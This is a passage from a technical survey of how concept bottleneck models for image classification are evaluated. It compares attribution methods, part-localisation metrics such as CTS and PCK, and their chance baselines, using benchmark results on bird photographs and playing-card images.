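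LRP's average distance was around 100 pixels, on images 299 pixels wide. Two random points in a square of that size are about 156 pixels apart on average, so the maps did better than chance. However, birds tend to fill the middle of the picture, so a peak placed anywhere on the bird might do about as well. The maps support this reading, since relevance spread over most of the bird, often with the eyes standing out. On one photograph of a wren, the maps for a brown crown and for pointed wings looked much alike.

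In the same study, Integrated Gradients put the peak about a third further from the part than LRP did, for the same network and photographs, so the difference must come from the method. Furby and colleagues attribute this to LRP grouping relevance into regions while Integrated Gradients scatters it over single pixels, but plain gradients also work pixel by pixel, and their distances were about as short as LRP's. A shorter distance also doesn't prove that LRP is more faithful to the network. If the network used the whole bird, a method that reliably peaked on the named part would score well by misrepresenting the network.

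Sundararajan and colleagues faced this difficulty when designing Integrated Gradients. They could not think of an experiment that would show whether a strange map was caused by a fault in the model, a fault in the method, or the artificial images used in the test. They therefore chose their method based on the mathematical properties it should have. One is completeness. Another is that two networks with identical outputs on every image should get identical maps, which LRP does not guarantee.

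Running the method where the model has good reason to localise can reduce the uncertainty. In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, the same four researchers applied LRP to CBMs trained on pictures of three playing cards, with one concept for each card in the deck. When they chose the cards at random, most concepts had 70–80% of their positive relevance on the correct card, compared with the third that an even spread over the cards would have given. When they used class-level labels, so that some cards always appeared together, most of the maps did not localise to the correct card. LRP can therefore show localisation when it is there, which makes it harder to attribute the results on CUB to the method alone. Playing cards are still an easier test than birds, because a card is large and has a clear border, whereas a bird's leg is thin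 and joins the body.

### How the method changes the ranking

For CBM-Bench, Alshami and colleagues compared six CBM variants under three attribution methods: Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, and Input×Gradient, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. For every map, they calculated the share of positive values inside the annotated region. The CUB results below are averaged over concepts and three training runs.

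| Model | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Input×Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.280 | 0.652 | 0.219 |
| CEM | 0.403 | 0.676 | 0.288 |
| MCBM | 0.260 | 0.525 | 0.293 |
| AR-CBM | 0.376 | 0.646 | 0.271 |
| SCBM-A | 0.371 | 0.684 | 0.293 |
| SCBM-G | 0.344 | 0.663 | 0.258 |

(MCBM limits the surplus information in each concept score, AR-CBM predicts the concepts one after another, and the two SCBMs model how concepts vary together.)

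CEM appears to localise best and MCBM worst under Grad-CAM, but MCBM ties for first under Input×Gradient. Alshami and colleagues measure the agreement between methods with rank correlations, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. On CUB, the correlation is 0.54 between Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM, and −0.03 between Input×Gradient and each of the other two.

The 0.54 is weak evidence that Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM rank models similarly. Guided Grad-CAM contains the Grad-CAM map as a factor, so some agreement is built in, and two unrelated rankings of six models would agree at least that well about 15% of the time. The two values of −0.03 are also weak evidence, since they come mostly from MCBM's move from last place to first. Without MCBM, the averages in the table give 0.7 for both of those pairs and only 0.2 for Grad-CAM with Guided Grad-CAM. Six models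 are too few to establish which methods agree in general, but the results do show that changing the method can reverse the order of particular models. On Pascal-Part, which has masks for object parts, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM correlate at 0.94, while their correlations with Input×Gradient are −0.37 and −0.26.

Some of this disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things. Grad-CAM shows which positions in a deep layer held features that raised the score, while Input×Gradient reflects how sensitive the score is to individual pixels. A model could do well on one and badly on the other without either calculation being wrong. A single ranking therefore compares combinations of a model and a method. The claim that one CBM localises better than another needs support from several methods, or a lead large enough to remain when the method changes, and many of the gaps in the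 table are only a few hundredths.

Comparisons between built-in and calculated maps need the same caution. Huang and colleagues used their own model's prototype maps, but they used attribution methods such as Grad-CAM for earlier CBMs, which had no built-in maps. Part of any difference between the models' scores may come from how the maps were made.

Alshami and colleagues reply that the overall weakness of localisation persists under all three methods and is "not an artifact of a single attribution method". The results on the two datasets with part masks support this. No model scores above 0.23 on PartImageNet or 0.10 on Pascal-Part with any method, although small parts would keep the share low even for a fairly good map. The evidence is weaker on CUB, where Guided Grad-CAM puts between 53% and 68% of the positive values inside the annotated region and Input×Gradient puts less than 30% there.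 All three methods also rely on gradients, so they could share a flaw that a different kind of test would reveal.

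## How a map is scored against a part, and how models do

A concept map has a value for every pixel of a photograph, while a part annotation is a point, a box or a mask. Researchers compare the two with several measures, and a map can pass one and fail another. Some measures are easy to satisfy by chance, so a score means little without knowing what a random map would score.

### The measures

Enlarge the map to the size of the photograph and let $L(p)$ be its value at pixel $p$. Let $p^*$ be the map's peak, $R$ the set of pixels in the annotated part, and $k$ the part's keypoint. The strictest measure counts a hit only if the peak lies inside the part:

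$$\text{hit} = \mathbf{1}[\,p^* \in R\,]$$

The model's score is the share of hits. Small parts are harder to hit, because the peak of a coarse map can be at the right grid position and still fall outside a bird's eye.

For CUB's keypoints, which need a tolerance, Saralajew and colleagues use PCK@0.15 (PCK stands for "percentage of correct keypoints"), mainly to compare body parts. It counts a hit if the peak is close to the keypoint relative to the size of the bird:

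$$\lVert p^* - k \rVert \;\le\; 0.15\sqrt{w^2 + h^2}$$

Here $w$ and $h$ are the width and height of the bird's bounding box, so the square root is the box's diagonal.

The concept trustworthiness score (CTS) of Huang and colleagues uses a tolerance fixed in pixels. It places a window $B(p^*)$, 90 pixels wide and 90 high, around the peak and counts a hit if the annotated part lies inside it. With $C$ concepts, and $I_c$ the set of images that contain concept $c$,

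$$\text{CTS} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{|I_c|}\sum_{x\in I_c}\mathbf{1}\big[\,R_c(x)\subseteq B(p^*_c(x))\,\big]$$

The inner sum gives the hit rate for one concept and the outer sum averages over concepts, so a rare concept counts as much as a common one.

In 2026, Yan and colleagues relaxed the rule for use with masks and boxes, counting a hit if the window overlaps the part at all, $R \cap B(p^*) \neq \varnothing$. A wing 100 pixels wide can never fit inside the window, so it is always a miss under the original formula, but under the relaxed one it is a hit if the window touches a wingtip. The two versions are identical for a single point, since a point that touches the window is also inside it.

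The energy pointing game uses the whole map instead of its peak. Alshami and colleagues define it as the share of the positive attribution that falls inside the mask:

$$\text{energy} = \frac{\sum_{p\in R}\max(L(p),0)}{\sum_{p}\max(L(p),0)}$$

This gives a number between 0 and 1 instead of a hit or a miss. A map that peaks on the wing but spreads most of its values over the rest of the bird scores low.

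Aysel and colleagues draw the region from the map instead of the annotation. Their concept location metric takes the pixels with the highest map values, up to a fixed share of the image, and checks whether the keypoint is among them. If $\Omega_j$ is this region for the concept ranked $j$th in importance for the predicted species, and $k_j$ is the matching keypoint, the score for the top $l$ concepts is

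$$\frac{1}{l}\sum_{j=1}^{l}\mathbf{1}[\,k_j\in\Omega_j\,]$$

They set the region to a twelfth, a quarter or half of the image. The formula doesn't require the concept to be present in the photograph. In the post-hoc CBMs they tested, the top concept was absent about half the time, so many of the scored maps are for attributes the bird doesn't have.

*Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) tests separately whether a map falls on the object and whether it favours the object's annotated parts, two questions that these measures tend to mix. Its background fraction is the share of the map's total that falls outside the object. Its keypoint emphasis ratio compares the map's average value in circles around the keypoints, which grow with the object, with its average value on the rest of the object. A map therefore does not score well on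 this ratio merely by covering the bird evenly. However, the ratio pools all the keypoints, so it does not show whether a wing score favours the wing.

### One map under five measures

The photograph of the yellow-winged bird is cropped to its bounding box and resized to 224 by 224 pixels. The wing's keypoint is at (120, 140), measured across and down from the top left corner. The map for "wing colour: yellow" peaks at (150, 110), on the bird's back just outside the wing. The wing mask covers 15% of the picture and contains 30% of the map's positive attribution.

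The CTS window runs from 105 to 195 across and from 65 to 155 down, so it covers the keypoint. For PCK, the distance from peak to keypoint is $\sqrt{30^2+30^2}$, or about 42 pixels. The bird's box fills the picture and has a diagonal of 317 pixels, which allows a distance of up to 47.5 pixels. For the concept location metric, suppose the highest values form a disc around the peak. A disc covering a twelfth of the picture has a radius of 36 pixels and misses the keypoint, while one covering a quarter has a radius of 63 pixels and includes it.

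| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Peak inside the wing mask | Miss |
| PCK@0.15 | Hit |
| CTS | Hit |
| Energy pointing game | 0.30 |
| Concept location, a twelfth of the picture | Miss |
| Concept location, a quarter of the picture | Hit |

This map gets the maximum score on both CTS and PCK, although 70% of its attribution lies outside the wing. Some of that 70% could be on the black cap without affecting either score.

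The peak is a hit under PCK here only because the bird fills the picture. If the bird's box were 150 pixels square, with the peak and keypoint in the same places, the PCK threshold would be only 32 pixels and the peak would be a miss. It would still be a hit under CTS, because the CTS window stays the same size whatever the bird's size.

### What chance would give

The chance levels below are the author's calculations and don't come from the papers. For the energy pointing game, the natural comparison is a uniform map, whose score equals the mask's share of the picture. The 0.30 in the example is therefore twice the chance level of 0.15. For the concept location metric, a randomly placed region includes the keypoint about 8.3%, 25% or 50% of the time, depending on the region's size.

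For CTS, the window covers 8,100 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224-pixel image, or about 16%. A random peak scores a hit 16% of the time if the keypoint is at least 45 pixels from every edge, and less often if it is closer. Yan and colleagues use 224-pixel images. Huang and colleagues don't give an input size in their main text, but 224 is usual for the networks they tested. On a 299-pixel image, the window would cover 9%.

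The PCK circle has a radius of 0.15 times the box's diagonal. In a square box, the radius is 0.21 times the side, and the circle covers about 14% of the box. In a box twice as long as it is high, the circle covers about 18%, so the measure is somewhat easier to satisfy for long, thin birds.

A random peak is a weak baseline, though, because even a poor concept map tends to peak somewhere on the bird. The bird-mask sizes that Alshami and colleagues list for CUB average about 12% of the photograph, so the CTS window has about the same area as a typical bird's outline. The next table shows how much landing on the bird helps. It assumes that keypoints are spread evenly over the bird's box and that, in the uncropped photograph, the box is half the picture's width and half its height.

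| Where the map peaks | CTS, cropped to the bird | CTS, uncropped |
|---|---|---|
| At random in the picture | 13% | 16% |
| At random in the bird's box | 13% | 41% |
| Always in the middle of the box | 16% | 65% |

These are rough estimates, since real keypoints are not spread evenly and birds vary in size, but the difference between the columns is large. On uncropped photographs, a map that locates the bird without distinguishing its parts could score from 40% to 65%. Under PCK, the same two kinds of map would score about 12% and 14% in a square box, with or without cropping, because the tolerance is smaller when the bird is smaller.

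### The 2024 benchmark

Huang and colleagues published the first systematic comparison in 2024, using photographs cropped to the bird. They tested CBMs on eight backbones, the large pre-trained networks that turn the image into features. They used Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, for the CBMs without built-in maps because it gave the highest scores of the methods they tried, a choice that favoured these older models.

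| Backbone | Standard CBM, CTS | Standard CBM, species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 22.6 | 77.2% |
| ResNet34 | 21.1 | 79.1% |
| ResNet152 | 18.9 | 79.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 24.6 | 78.8% |
| DenseNet-161 | 26.2 | 80.4% |
| DeiT-Ti | 13.7 | 78.3% |
| DeiT-S | 12.4 | 79.6% |
| Swin-S | 11.7 | 81.5% |

The first five backbones are convolutional networks, and they score a few points above chance, which is 13–16% on cropped photographs. The last three are transformers, and they score at or slightly below chance. Swin-S has the best species accuracy in the table and the worst localisation.

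The other older designs in the benchmark did little better on transformers, where the twelve scores across the four designs ranged from 10.4 to 18.4. Scores on convolutional networks varied more, and a post-hoc CBM reached 46.4 on DenseNet-121. It is hard to tell how much the low transformer scores reflect the models, because the Grad-CAM family was developed for convolutional networks, and in a transformer the peak may not mark where the evidence came from.

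Huang and colleagues conclude from these scores that most of the standard CBM's concepts are untrustworthy. The comparison with chance supports a narrower conclusion, that for most backbones the map's peak carried little information about where the named part was.

### Current scores on CUB

In 2026, Yan and colleagues compared twelve existing CBMs on the same data splits. The main experiment used the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, in a transformer version called ViT-L/14. They repeated it with RN50, a convolutional version of CLIP. They applied Grad-CAM to every model, with these results on CUB:

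| Model | CTS, ViT-L/14 | CTS, RN50 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential CBM | 56.2 | 38.2 |
| Joint CBM | 53.1 | 27.8 |
| PGCM | 51.7 | 53.5 |
| CEM | 47.2 | 42.0 |
| PCBM-CAV | 36.5 | 40.9 |
| Minimal CBM | 36.0 | 33.7 |
| LF-CBM | 34.3 | 24.2 |
| PS-CBM | 34.3 | 32.0 |
| LM4CV | 32.0 | 29.7 |
| ProtoCBM | 27.6 | 40.7 |
| SL-CBM | 24.3 | 29.2 |
| VLG-CBM | 22.4 | 24.8 |

(The sequential and joint CBMs are Koh and colleagues' design with its two halves trained separately or together. ProtoCBM is Huang and colleagues' prototype model. LF-CBM, LM4CV, PS-CBM and VLG-CBM take their concepts from language models or from matching images with text instead of from human labels.)

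Every score is above the 16% that a random peak would get. A peak placed at random in the bird's box would score about 41% on uncropped photographs, and only the top four models on ViT-L/14 beat that. None reaches the 65% estimated for a peak in the middle of the bird. These comparisons are relevant because the CUB photographs in this study get CLIP's usual resizing and centre crop, apparently with no crop to the bird. The scores are what one would expect from maps that often find the bird but don't reliably find the part. They don't prove this, because a map that marks the right part half the time and the background otherwise could score the same.

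PGCM learns to divide the image into parts from the region annotations, so it is a partial exception among models not trained to localise. The joint CBM on RN50 identified only 3.5% of the species correctly, so its training had evidently failed and its score of 27.8 is little evidence about the design. Yan and colleagues also count a concept as a miss if a model leaves it out of its vocabulary, which may lower the scores of models that choose their own concepts.

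The layer a map comes from may also matter. On ViT-L/14, the researchers took the maps of ProtoCBM, SL-CBM and PGCM from the output of the last transformer block. Most of the other models use only one summary of the whole image, so their maps had to come from the input to that block. Apart from PGCM, the models with maps from the output are near the bottom of the table. On RN50, where all maps come from the same stage, ProtoCBM rises from tenth to fourth.

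Yan and colleagues also trained their own model without its location losses, using only concept and class labels. Its CTS on CUB was 17.8, about the level of a random peak, while it identified 86.2% of the species. Adding the location losses raised CTS to 98.4 but barely changed concept prediction. Average precision, which is higher when a model scores photographs that have the concept above those that don't, was 32.8% without the losses and 32.0% with them. Concept prediction can therefore be equally good whether the peaks are almost always near the named part or no closer than chance.

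### Why large parts score higher

On datasets with masks, the overlap rule makes large parts easier to hit. Suppose a beak is 40 pixels wide and 20 high. The window overlaps the beak whenever the peak falls within a 130 by 110 pixel area, so a random peak scores a hit about 28% of the time. The original rule requires the whole beak to be inside the window, which reduces the chance to 7%.

Yan and colleagues report hit rates by region size, and their results for PACO-LVIS, the dataset of everyday objects, can be compared with this effect. The chance column assumes a square part well away from the edges of the image.

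| Part's share of image | Chance | Sequential CBM | CEM | ProtoCBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 16–25% | 34.4% | 32.6% | 19.8% |
| 1–2% | 25–30% | 41.1% | 41.3% | 27.4% |
| 2–5% | 30–39% | 54.1% | 55.6% | 38.4% |
| 5–10% | 39–52% | 66.1% | 67.0% | 49.8% |
| 10–20% | 52–72% | 76.0% | 75.3% | 58.5% |
| Over 20% | Over 72% | 88.0% | 88.1% | 81.9% |

The sequential CBM's hit rate rises from 34% on the smallest parts to 88% on the largest, but the hit rate expected by chance rises almost as steeply. The model stays modestly above chance over most of the range. ProtoCBM's scores are within the chance range in every row. A dataset with larger parts would raise all of these models' averages without any improvement in their maps.

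### Energy scores and concept accuracy

CBM-Bench lets us compare localisation and concept accuracy in the same models. The next table gives the range across its six CBM variants. The chance column is the average mask size, calculated from the sizes Alshami and colleagues list for the training photographs.

| | CUB | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy | 72–96% | 98–99% | 77–97% |
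| Energy, uniform map (chance) | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Energy, Grad-CAM | 0.26–0.40 | 0.11–0.17 | 0.06–0.07 |
| Energy, Guided Grad-CAM | 0.53–0.68 | 0.20–0.23 | 0.08–0.10 |
| Energy, Input×Gradient | 0.22–0.29 | 0.11–0.12 | 0.05–0.06 |

On Pascal-Part, a map with the same value at every pixel would score about as well as the Input×Gradient maps and only slightly worse than the Grad-CAM maps. Even so, five of the six models predict the dataset's concepts with 96% or 97% accuracy. The maps beat chance more clearly on PartImageNet, scoring one and a half to three times the chance level, but most of the attribution still falls outside the named part.

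The low absolute scores make the problem look slightly worse than it is. The average eyebrow in Pascal-Part covers about 0.1% of the picture, so a coarse map centred exactly on it would still put nearly all its attribution outside it. The concept accuracies are also inflated, because most parts are absent from most pictures.

The CUB scores probably measure whether a map stays on the bird, not whether it stays on the named part. CUB has no part masks, and the mask sizes in CBM-Bench are for whole birds. If the scores use those masks, a map for "wing colour: yellow" can score well by falling anywhere on the bird. The standard CBM's Grad-CAM score of 0.28 would then mean that 72% of the attribution fell on the background. Some of that would be blur, because coarse grid positions at the bird's edge spill over into the leaves and sky. A higher score would still not show that the model could tell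 a wing from a cap.

Concept accuracy is also a poor predictor of which model localises better. On CUB, MCBM predicts concepts with 72% accuracy and the standard CBM with 95%, yet their Grad-CAM scores are 0.26 and 0.28, and MCBM scores higher with Input×Gradient.

Aysel and colleagues found a similarly small advantage over chance in post-hoc CBMs. For the most important concept in each prediction, the highlighted region included the keypoint 13.3% of the time when it covered a twelfth of the image (8.3% by chance), 33.4% at a quarter (25% by chance) and 59.0% at half (50% by chance). For the five most important concepts together, the scores were 12.9%, 31.8% and 53.9%. They stress that even with half the image highlighted, the keypoint was outside the region 41% of the time, though random highlighting would miss it 50% of the time.

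The 13.3% is also a little puzzling, because the heat in the paper's example maps often covers the bird's whole body. If the photographs were not cropped to the bird, a highlighted region that filled a twelfth of the image and lay entirely on a typical bird would cover about two-thirds of the bird, and should include the right keypoint far more than 13% of the time. Much of the highlighted region was therefore probably on the background, or the photographs were cropped more tightly than the paper describes.

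### Two scores for ProtoCBM

ProtoCBM scored 62.8 on CUB in the paper that introduced it and 27.6 in the 2026 comparison. Both figures carry the name CTS, but the two tests differ in several ways:

| | Huang and colleagues | Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CTS on CUB | 62.8 | 27.6 |
| Backbone | ResNet18 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
| Photographs | Cropped to the bird | Resized and centre-cropped |
| Concept map | Average of ten prototype maps | Grad-CAM |
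| Concept labels | Processed as by Koh and colleagues | Instance-level |
| General hit rule | Part inside the window | Part overlaps the window |

The difference in the hit rule is the most visible, but it probably explains little of the gap on CUB. Yan and colleagues use the annotated part locations there and require the window to contain the point, which they describe as following the original protocol. The rules could still differ for concepts with several keypoints, such as both wings, if the original requires all of them to be inside the window. In any case, overlap is the easier condition, so the change could only have raised the later score.

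The backbone accounts for more of the difference in scores. In the 2026 paper, switching from ViT-L/14 to RN50 raises ProtoCBM's score from 27.6 to 40.7. In the 2024 paper, ProtoCBM scored between 62.8 and 70.5 on ResNets and between 42.4 and 47.2 on transformers. It seems to score about 13 to 28 points lower with a transformer, though the 2026 switch also changed which layer the map came from.

That leaves a 22-point gap between two convolutional networks, which scored 40.7 and 62.8. The change of map probably contributed. Huang and colleagues scored prototype maps trained to align with the image, whereas the later test used Grad-CAM. The labels and training images also changed, and ProtoCBM predicted the instance-level concepts poorly on RN50, with an average precision of 16.2%. Nobody has changed these factors one at a time, so the size of each effect is unknown.

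The score also depends on the averaging method. ProtoCBM's 27.6 gives every concept equal weight. When Yan and colleagues instead weighted every image-concept pair equally, the score on the same maps rose to 35.9.

Scores can't be simply converted between the papers, because the changes raised some models' scores and lowered others'. On transformers, the standard CBM scored 12 to 14 in 2024, and the joint CBM, its closest counterpart, scored 53.1 in 2026. Uncropped photographs could explain much of that rise, since any map that peaks on the bird scores better on them. ProtoCBM was tested on the same uncropped photographs, but its score fell. It led the standard CBM by about 40 points in the first paper and trailed the joint CBM by 25 in the second.

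## Consistency across images and correlated attributes

A researcher can be fairly sure that hits in a localisation test aren't due to luck if they recur across many photographs. If the wing takes up 30% of the bird's outline, peaks placed at random on the bird have about a 1 in 600 chance of hitting the wing in at least 8 photographs out of 10.

Consistent results across images don't rule out that the classifier is using a correlated attribute instead of the named one. If the score for yellow wings depends on the black cap, the map will peak on the head each time, and adding more photographs of the same species will only reduce the margin of error.

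### Consistency without a named part

Some measures check whether a model's maps agree with each other, without checking which part they fall on. One is semantic coherence, which Alshami and colleagues introduced in CBM-Bench. It uses DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, to describe what each map highlights. Let $D(p)$ be DINOv2's list of features at pixel $p$ and $L_c(p)$ the map for concept $c$. The first step averages the features, weighted by the map's positive values, and scales the result to length 1:

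$$v_c(x)=\frac{\sum_p \max(L_c(p),0)\,D(p)}{\sum_p \max(L_c(p),0)},\qquad u_c(x)=\frac{v_c(x)}{\lVert v_c(x)\rVert}$$

The second step compares every pair among the $n$ photographs that contain the concept and averages the similarities:

$$S_c=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}u_c(x_i)\cdot u_c(x_j)$$

Across the six CBM variants, the average score was 46–52% on CUB, 42–45% on PartImageNet and 34–40% on Pascal-Part. These scores are average similarities, not the share of photographs that agree. Alshami and colleagues consider the maps fairly consistent but too broad, and warn that they can be "consistently wrong", for example by covering the whole object instead of the part. They say scores are lower on Pascal-Part because its parts are smaller. CUB may also score higher because it contains only birds, so any two highlighted regions probably have something in common.

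Different faults can produce the same score. Suppose two wings have a similarity of 0.8, and a wing and a head have a similarity of 0.2. A map that highlights the wing in half the photographs and the head in the other half scores about 0.5. A map that always covers the whole bird might score the same. For models that discover their own concepts, Alshami and colleagues add a visual polysemanticity score, which takes the 15 photographs with the highest scores for a concept and checks whether the highlighted regions form separate clusters. This check could distinguish the two maps, but a map that always highlights the head would pass, because its regions would form a single cluster.

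The other main measure comes from part-prototype networks. These classify an image by comparing its regions with learned prototypes, several per class, each of which is meant to represent a part such as a sparrow's wing. Before they proposed the CTS, some of the same researchers worked on these networks. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, complained that the evidence for their interpretability was a few example pictures, and defined a consistency score:

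1. For each test image of the prototype's class, draw a box of fixed size around the prototype's peak and record which annotated parts are inside.
2. For each part $i$, calculate $a_{ji}$, the share of these images in which prototype $j$'s box contains the part.
3. Call the prototype consistent if its most frequent part reaches a threshold $\mu$.

With $M$ prototypes, the network's score is the share that are consistent:

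$$S_{\text{con}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\big[\max_i a_{ji}\ge\mu\big]$$

CTS uses the same kind of box but requires it to contain the part mentioned in the concept's name. Prototypes have no names, so any part counts toward the consistency score. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) gives a bird's head as its example of an area that a consistent prototype might pick out.

*OPAL* (2026), a prototype model, had a consistency score of 50.5 on CUB, the second-best result in its comparison, so only about half of its prototypes stayed on the same part across images. Removing two components barely changed the model's accuracy but markedly lowered its consistency, so accuracy was a poor guide to consistency. This qualifies an earlier finding by Huang and colleagues that more accurate part-prototype networks also tend to be more consistent.

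The consistency score may even be biased towards prototypes that locate the head. Seven of CUB's 15 keypoints are close together on the head, so a box there usually contains several of them. CUB also labels the left and right wings separately. If the test keeps them separate, a prototype that always locates the nearer wing will match the left wing in about half of the side-on photographs and the right wing in the rest, so it will fail a threshold of 0.8.

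The next table compares three imaginary maps for "wing colour: yellow". It uses the similarities from the example above, also sets the similarity between two heads to 0.8, and counts both wings as one part.

| Where the map falls | Semantic coherence | Consistent at $\mu = 0.8$ | Peak on the wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on the wing | 0.8 | Yes | 100% |
| Always on the head | 0.8 | Yes | 0% |
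| Half on the wing, half on the head | 0.5 | No | 50% |

On both consistency measures, the map that is always wrong scores as well as the one that is always right and better than the one that is right half the time.

### The head as a stand-in

Saralajew and colleagues found a real model that behaves much like the second row. They trained their BagNet model, whose peaks have an exact location, without part locations, once with class-level labels and once with instance-level labels. They then measured PCK@0.15, the share of peaks close to the right keypoint.

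| Part named in the concept | Class-level labels | Instance-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The formula in the paper's appendix divides distances by the image width instead of the diagonal of the bird's bounding box. This reduces the tolerance to about 34 pixels, so a randomly placed peak would score about 7%, half the chance level calculated earlier for the diagonal.

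With class-level labels, the peaks for tail and leg concepts were near the right part less often than random peaks would be. The 0.80 for head concepts is also weaker evidence of accurate localization than it seems, because head concepts will score well if most peaks fall on the head whatever the concept. The overall average hides most of the change between the two versions, rising only from 0.42 to 0.48 while the body gains 28 points and the head loses 21.

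Saralajew and colleagues printed the five highest-scoring patches for each of three concepts, including "wing colour: yellow". With class-level labels, the patches often came from heads, even for concepts unrelated to the head. With instance-level labels, the wing-colour patches matched the wing better.

Saralajew and colleagues attribute the head's role to the class-level labels. Since the species determines every label, the highly distinctive head predicts wing, belly and tail attributes well.

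Visibility probably adds to the effect. Suppose the wing is visible in 70% of the photographs of a yellow-winged species and the head in 98%. Class-level labels mark the wing as yellow in all of them. A patch detector that responds only to yellow wings will miss 30% of these labels, while one that responds to the species' head will miss 2%. The loss therefore favours the head detector, even though the wing detector is the one that detects the named attribute. Instance-level labels remove much of this advantage, because annotators usually don't mark a wing as yellow when they can't see it.

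They don't remove all of it, since the species still predicts most of what an annotator would mark. Tail and leg concepts also stay at or below chance. Saralajew and colleagues suggest this is because these parts are small and at the edge of the bird, and the model's grid is too coarse for them. The grid's coarseness can't explain much, because its positions are 8 pixels apart and the tolerance is 34 pixels.

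### Rival parts and rival attributes

A stricter test in the same study asks whether the peak is nearer to the right part than to a rival part with the same attribute. For "wing colour: yellow", the rival could be "belly colour: yellow". For two such concepts $c_1$ and $c_2$, with keypoints $k_1$ and $k_2$, and with $p^*_1$ as the peak for $c_1$, the score is the share of cases in which

$$\lVert p^*_1-k_1\rVert<\lVert p^*_1-k_2\rVert$$

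The test is useful because a classifier can't score above chance by using one feature as a stand-in for two correlated attributes. If the maps for yellow wings and yellow bellies both peak at the same point on the head, that point is nearer to one of the two parts, so one concept passes and the other fails. The average score is then 0.5, the chance level.

The model trained on class-level labels scored 0.519, and the one trained on instance-level labels scored 0.569. The PCK scores for the body and wing show that better labels brought the peaks into roughly the right area much more often, but they seldom helped the model distinguish one part from another. Some of these comparisons are hard. The belly and breast are next to each other, and on an all-yellow bird they look much alike. The average doesn't show how much of the failure comes from such pairs.

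This test keeps the attribute fixed and varies the part. The reverse is impossible with part locations alone, because every wing concept has the same annotated region. The table that Saralajew and colleagues use matches all concepts whose names begin with "wing" to the two wing keypoints, whether they describe yellow, brown or striped wings.

A model that has learned only to find wings would give high scores to "yellow wing", "brown wing" and "black wing" on every bird, and each map would peak on the wing. The usual test includes only concepts that are present and that the model predicts as present, so this model would get a perfect localisation score for every wing colour. It would also pass the rival-part test, because its peaks would be closer to the wing than to the belly.

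Measuring concept accuracy would expose this crude version, which labels every wing yellow, brown and black at once. But it would miss a model that places the peak on the wing and infers the colour from the species. To catch that, researchers have to change only the wing's colour.

### How well correlated attributes can predict each other

Raman and colleagues prove a theorem about how accurately a concept can be predicted from other concepts. Suppose a model already knows some of a bird's attributes and has to predict whether its wing is yellow. Call a fact such as "the cap is black" a cue. The theorem has three quantities:

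- $s$ is the number of cues.
- $\beta$ is a minimum frequency: each cue is true in at least this share of photographs.
- $\alpha$ is a maximum error rate: when a cue is true, the value it suggests for the unknown concept is wrong at most this often.

There is then a rule that uses only the known concepts and has an error of at most

$$\alpha+(1-\beta)^s$$

The rule constructed in the proof checks the cues one at a time and follows the first one that is true. If none is true, it predicts that the concept is absent. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $s = 4$, following a cue is wrong at most 10% of the time. The chance that all four cues are false is at most $0.5^4 = 0.0625$, and the proof counts every such case as an error. The total error rate is at most $0.1 + 0.0625 = 0.1625$, so the rule is right in at least 83.75% of photographs without using the wing.

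The proof multiplies the probabilities as if the cues were independent, and it assumes that a cue is just as reliable when the earlier cues are false. The theorem states neither condition. Attributes of birds often occur together, so suppose the four cues are all true in half the photographs and all false in the other half. They then give no more information than one cue. If half the birds have yellow wings when the cues are false, no rule based on the cues can have an error below $0.5\times0.1+0.5\times0.5=0.3$, almost twice the stated bound.

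Even where the bound holds, it shows only that an accurate rule exists. It doesn't show that training would find this rule, that a given model uses it, or that a rule based on the wing would be less accurate. It also doesn't show where the model's concept maps would peak. An error rate of 16.25% is poor for a rare concept, since a model that always predicted "absent" would be wrong only about 10% of the time on the average CUB concept.

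The theorem is still a reason for caution with datasets whose concepts are strongly correlated. Class-level labels on CUB are an extreme case, because a few attributes can greatly narrow down the possible species, and the species determines all the other attributes.

More varied training data should weaken these ties. Raman and colleagues tested this by training models on between 25% and 100% of the available concept combinations and measuring how far a concept's score could differ between images in which the concept had the same true value. A large difference means that something other than the concept is affecting the score. Training on more combinations reduced the difference on all three datasets. With half of the combinations, the difference was 0.06 on simple drawn shapes and 0.14 on both CUB and COCO, a set of everyday scenes. Dropping combinations also meant dropping the images that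 contained them, so some of the improvement may come from having more data.

### Separating the concepts with playing cards

The playing-card experiments in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* isolate the effect of co-occurrence better than experiments on CUB. Switching from class-level to instance-level labels on CUB changes both the accuracy of the labels and how strongly the concepts are correlated. In the card pictures, every labelled card is visible, so the labels are accurate in every version of the dataset.

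Each version has 10,000 images, with the type of poker hand as the class. In one version, the cards are random. In another, the types of hand are balanced, and some cards appear together more often than others. In the class-level version, each type of hand always consists of the same three cards, so only 11 cards are used.

The maps for the balanced hands were about as good as those for the random cards, so some correlation between cards was harmless as long as each card also appeared with different cards. Most maps for the fixed hands missed the right card, and in those hands cards often appeared only with the same other cards. For example, the two and four of hearts appeared only in the straight flush, always together, so the model could not learn from training which picture belonged to which name.

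None of this was visible in the concept accuracy. The fixed hands had the worst maps but the highest accuracy, at 99.99%, compared with 99.93% for the random cards and 99.91% for the balanced hands.

Two cards in the fixed hands were localised properly, the four of clubs and the four of spades. Each appeared in two types of hand with different companions. The five of clubs also scored well, but only because the model used it as evidence for every card in its class. It appeared only in the pair, alongside the five of diamonds and the ten of hearts, and the maps for those two cards also put their relevance on the five of clubs. Like the head of a bird, it was the most distinctive part of its class.

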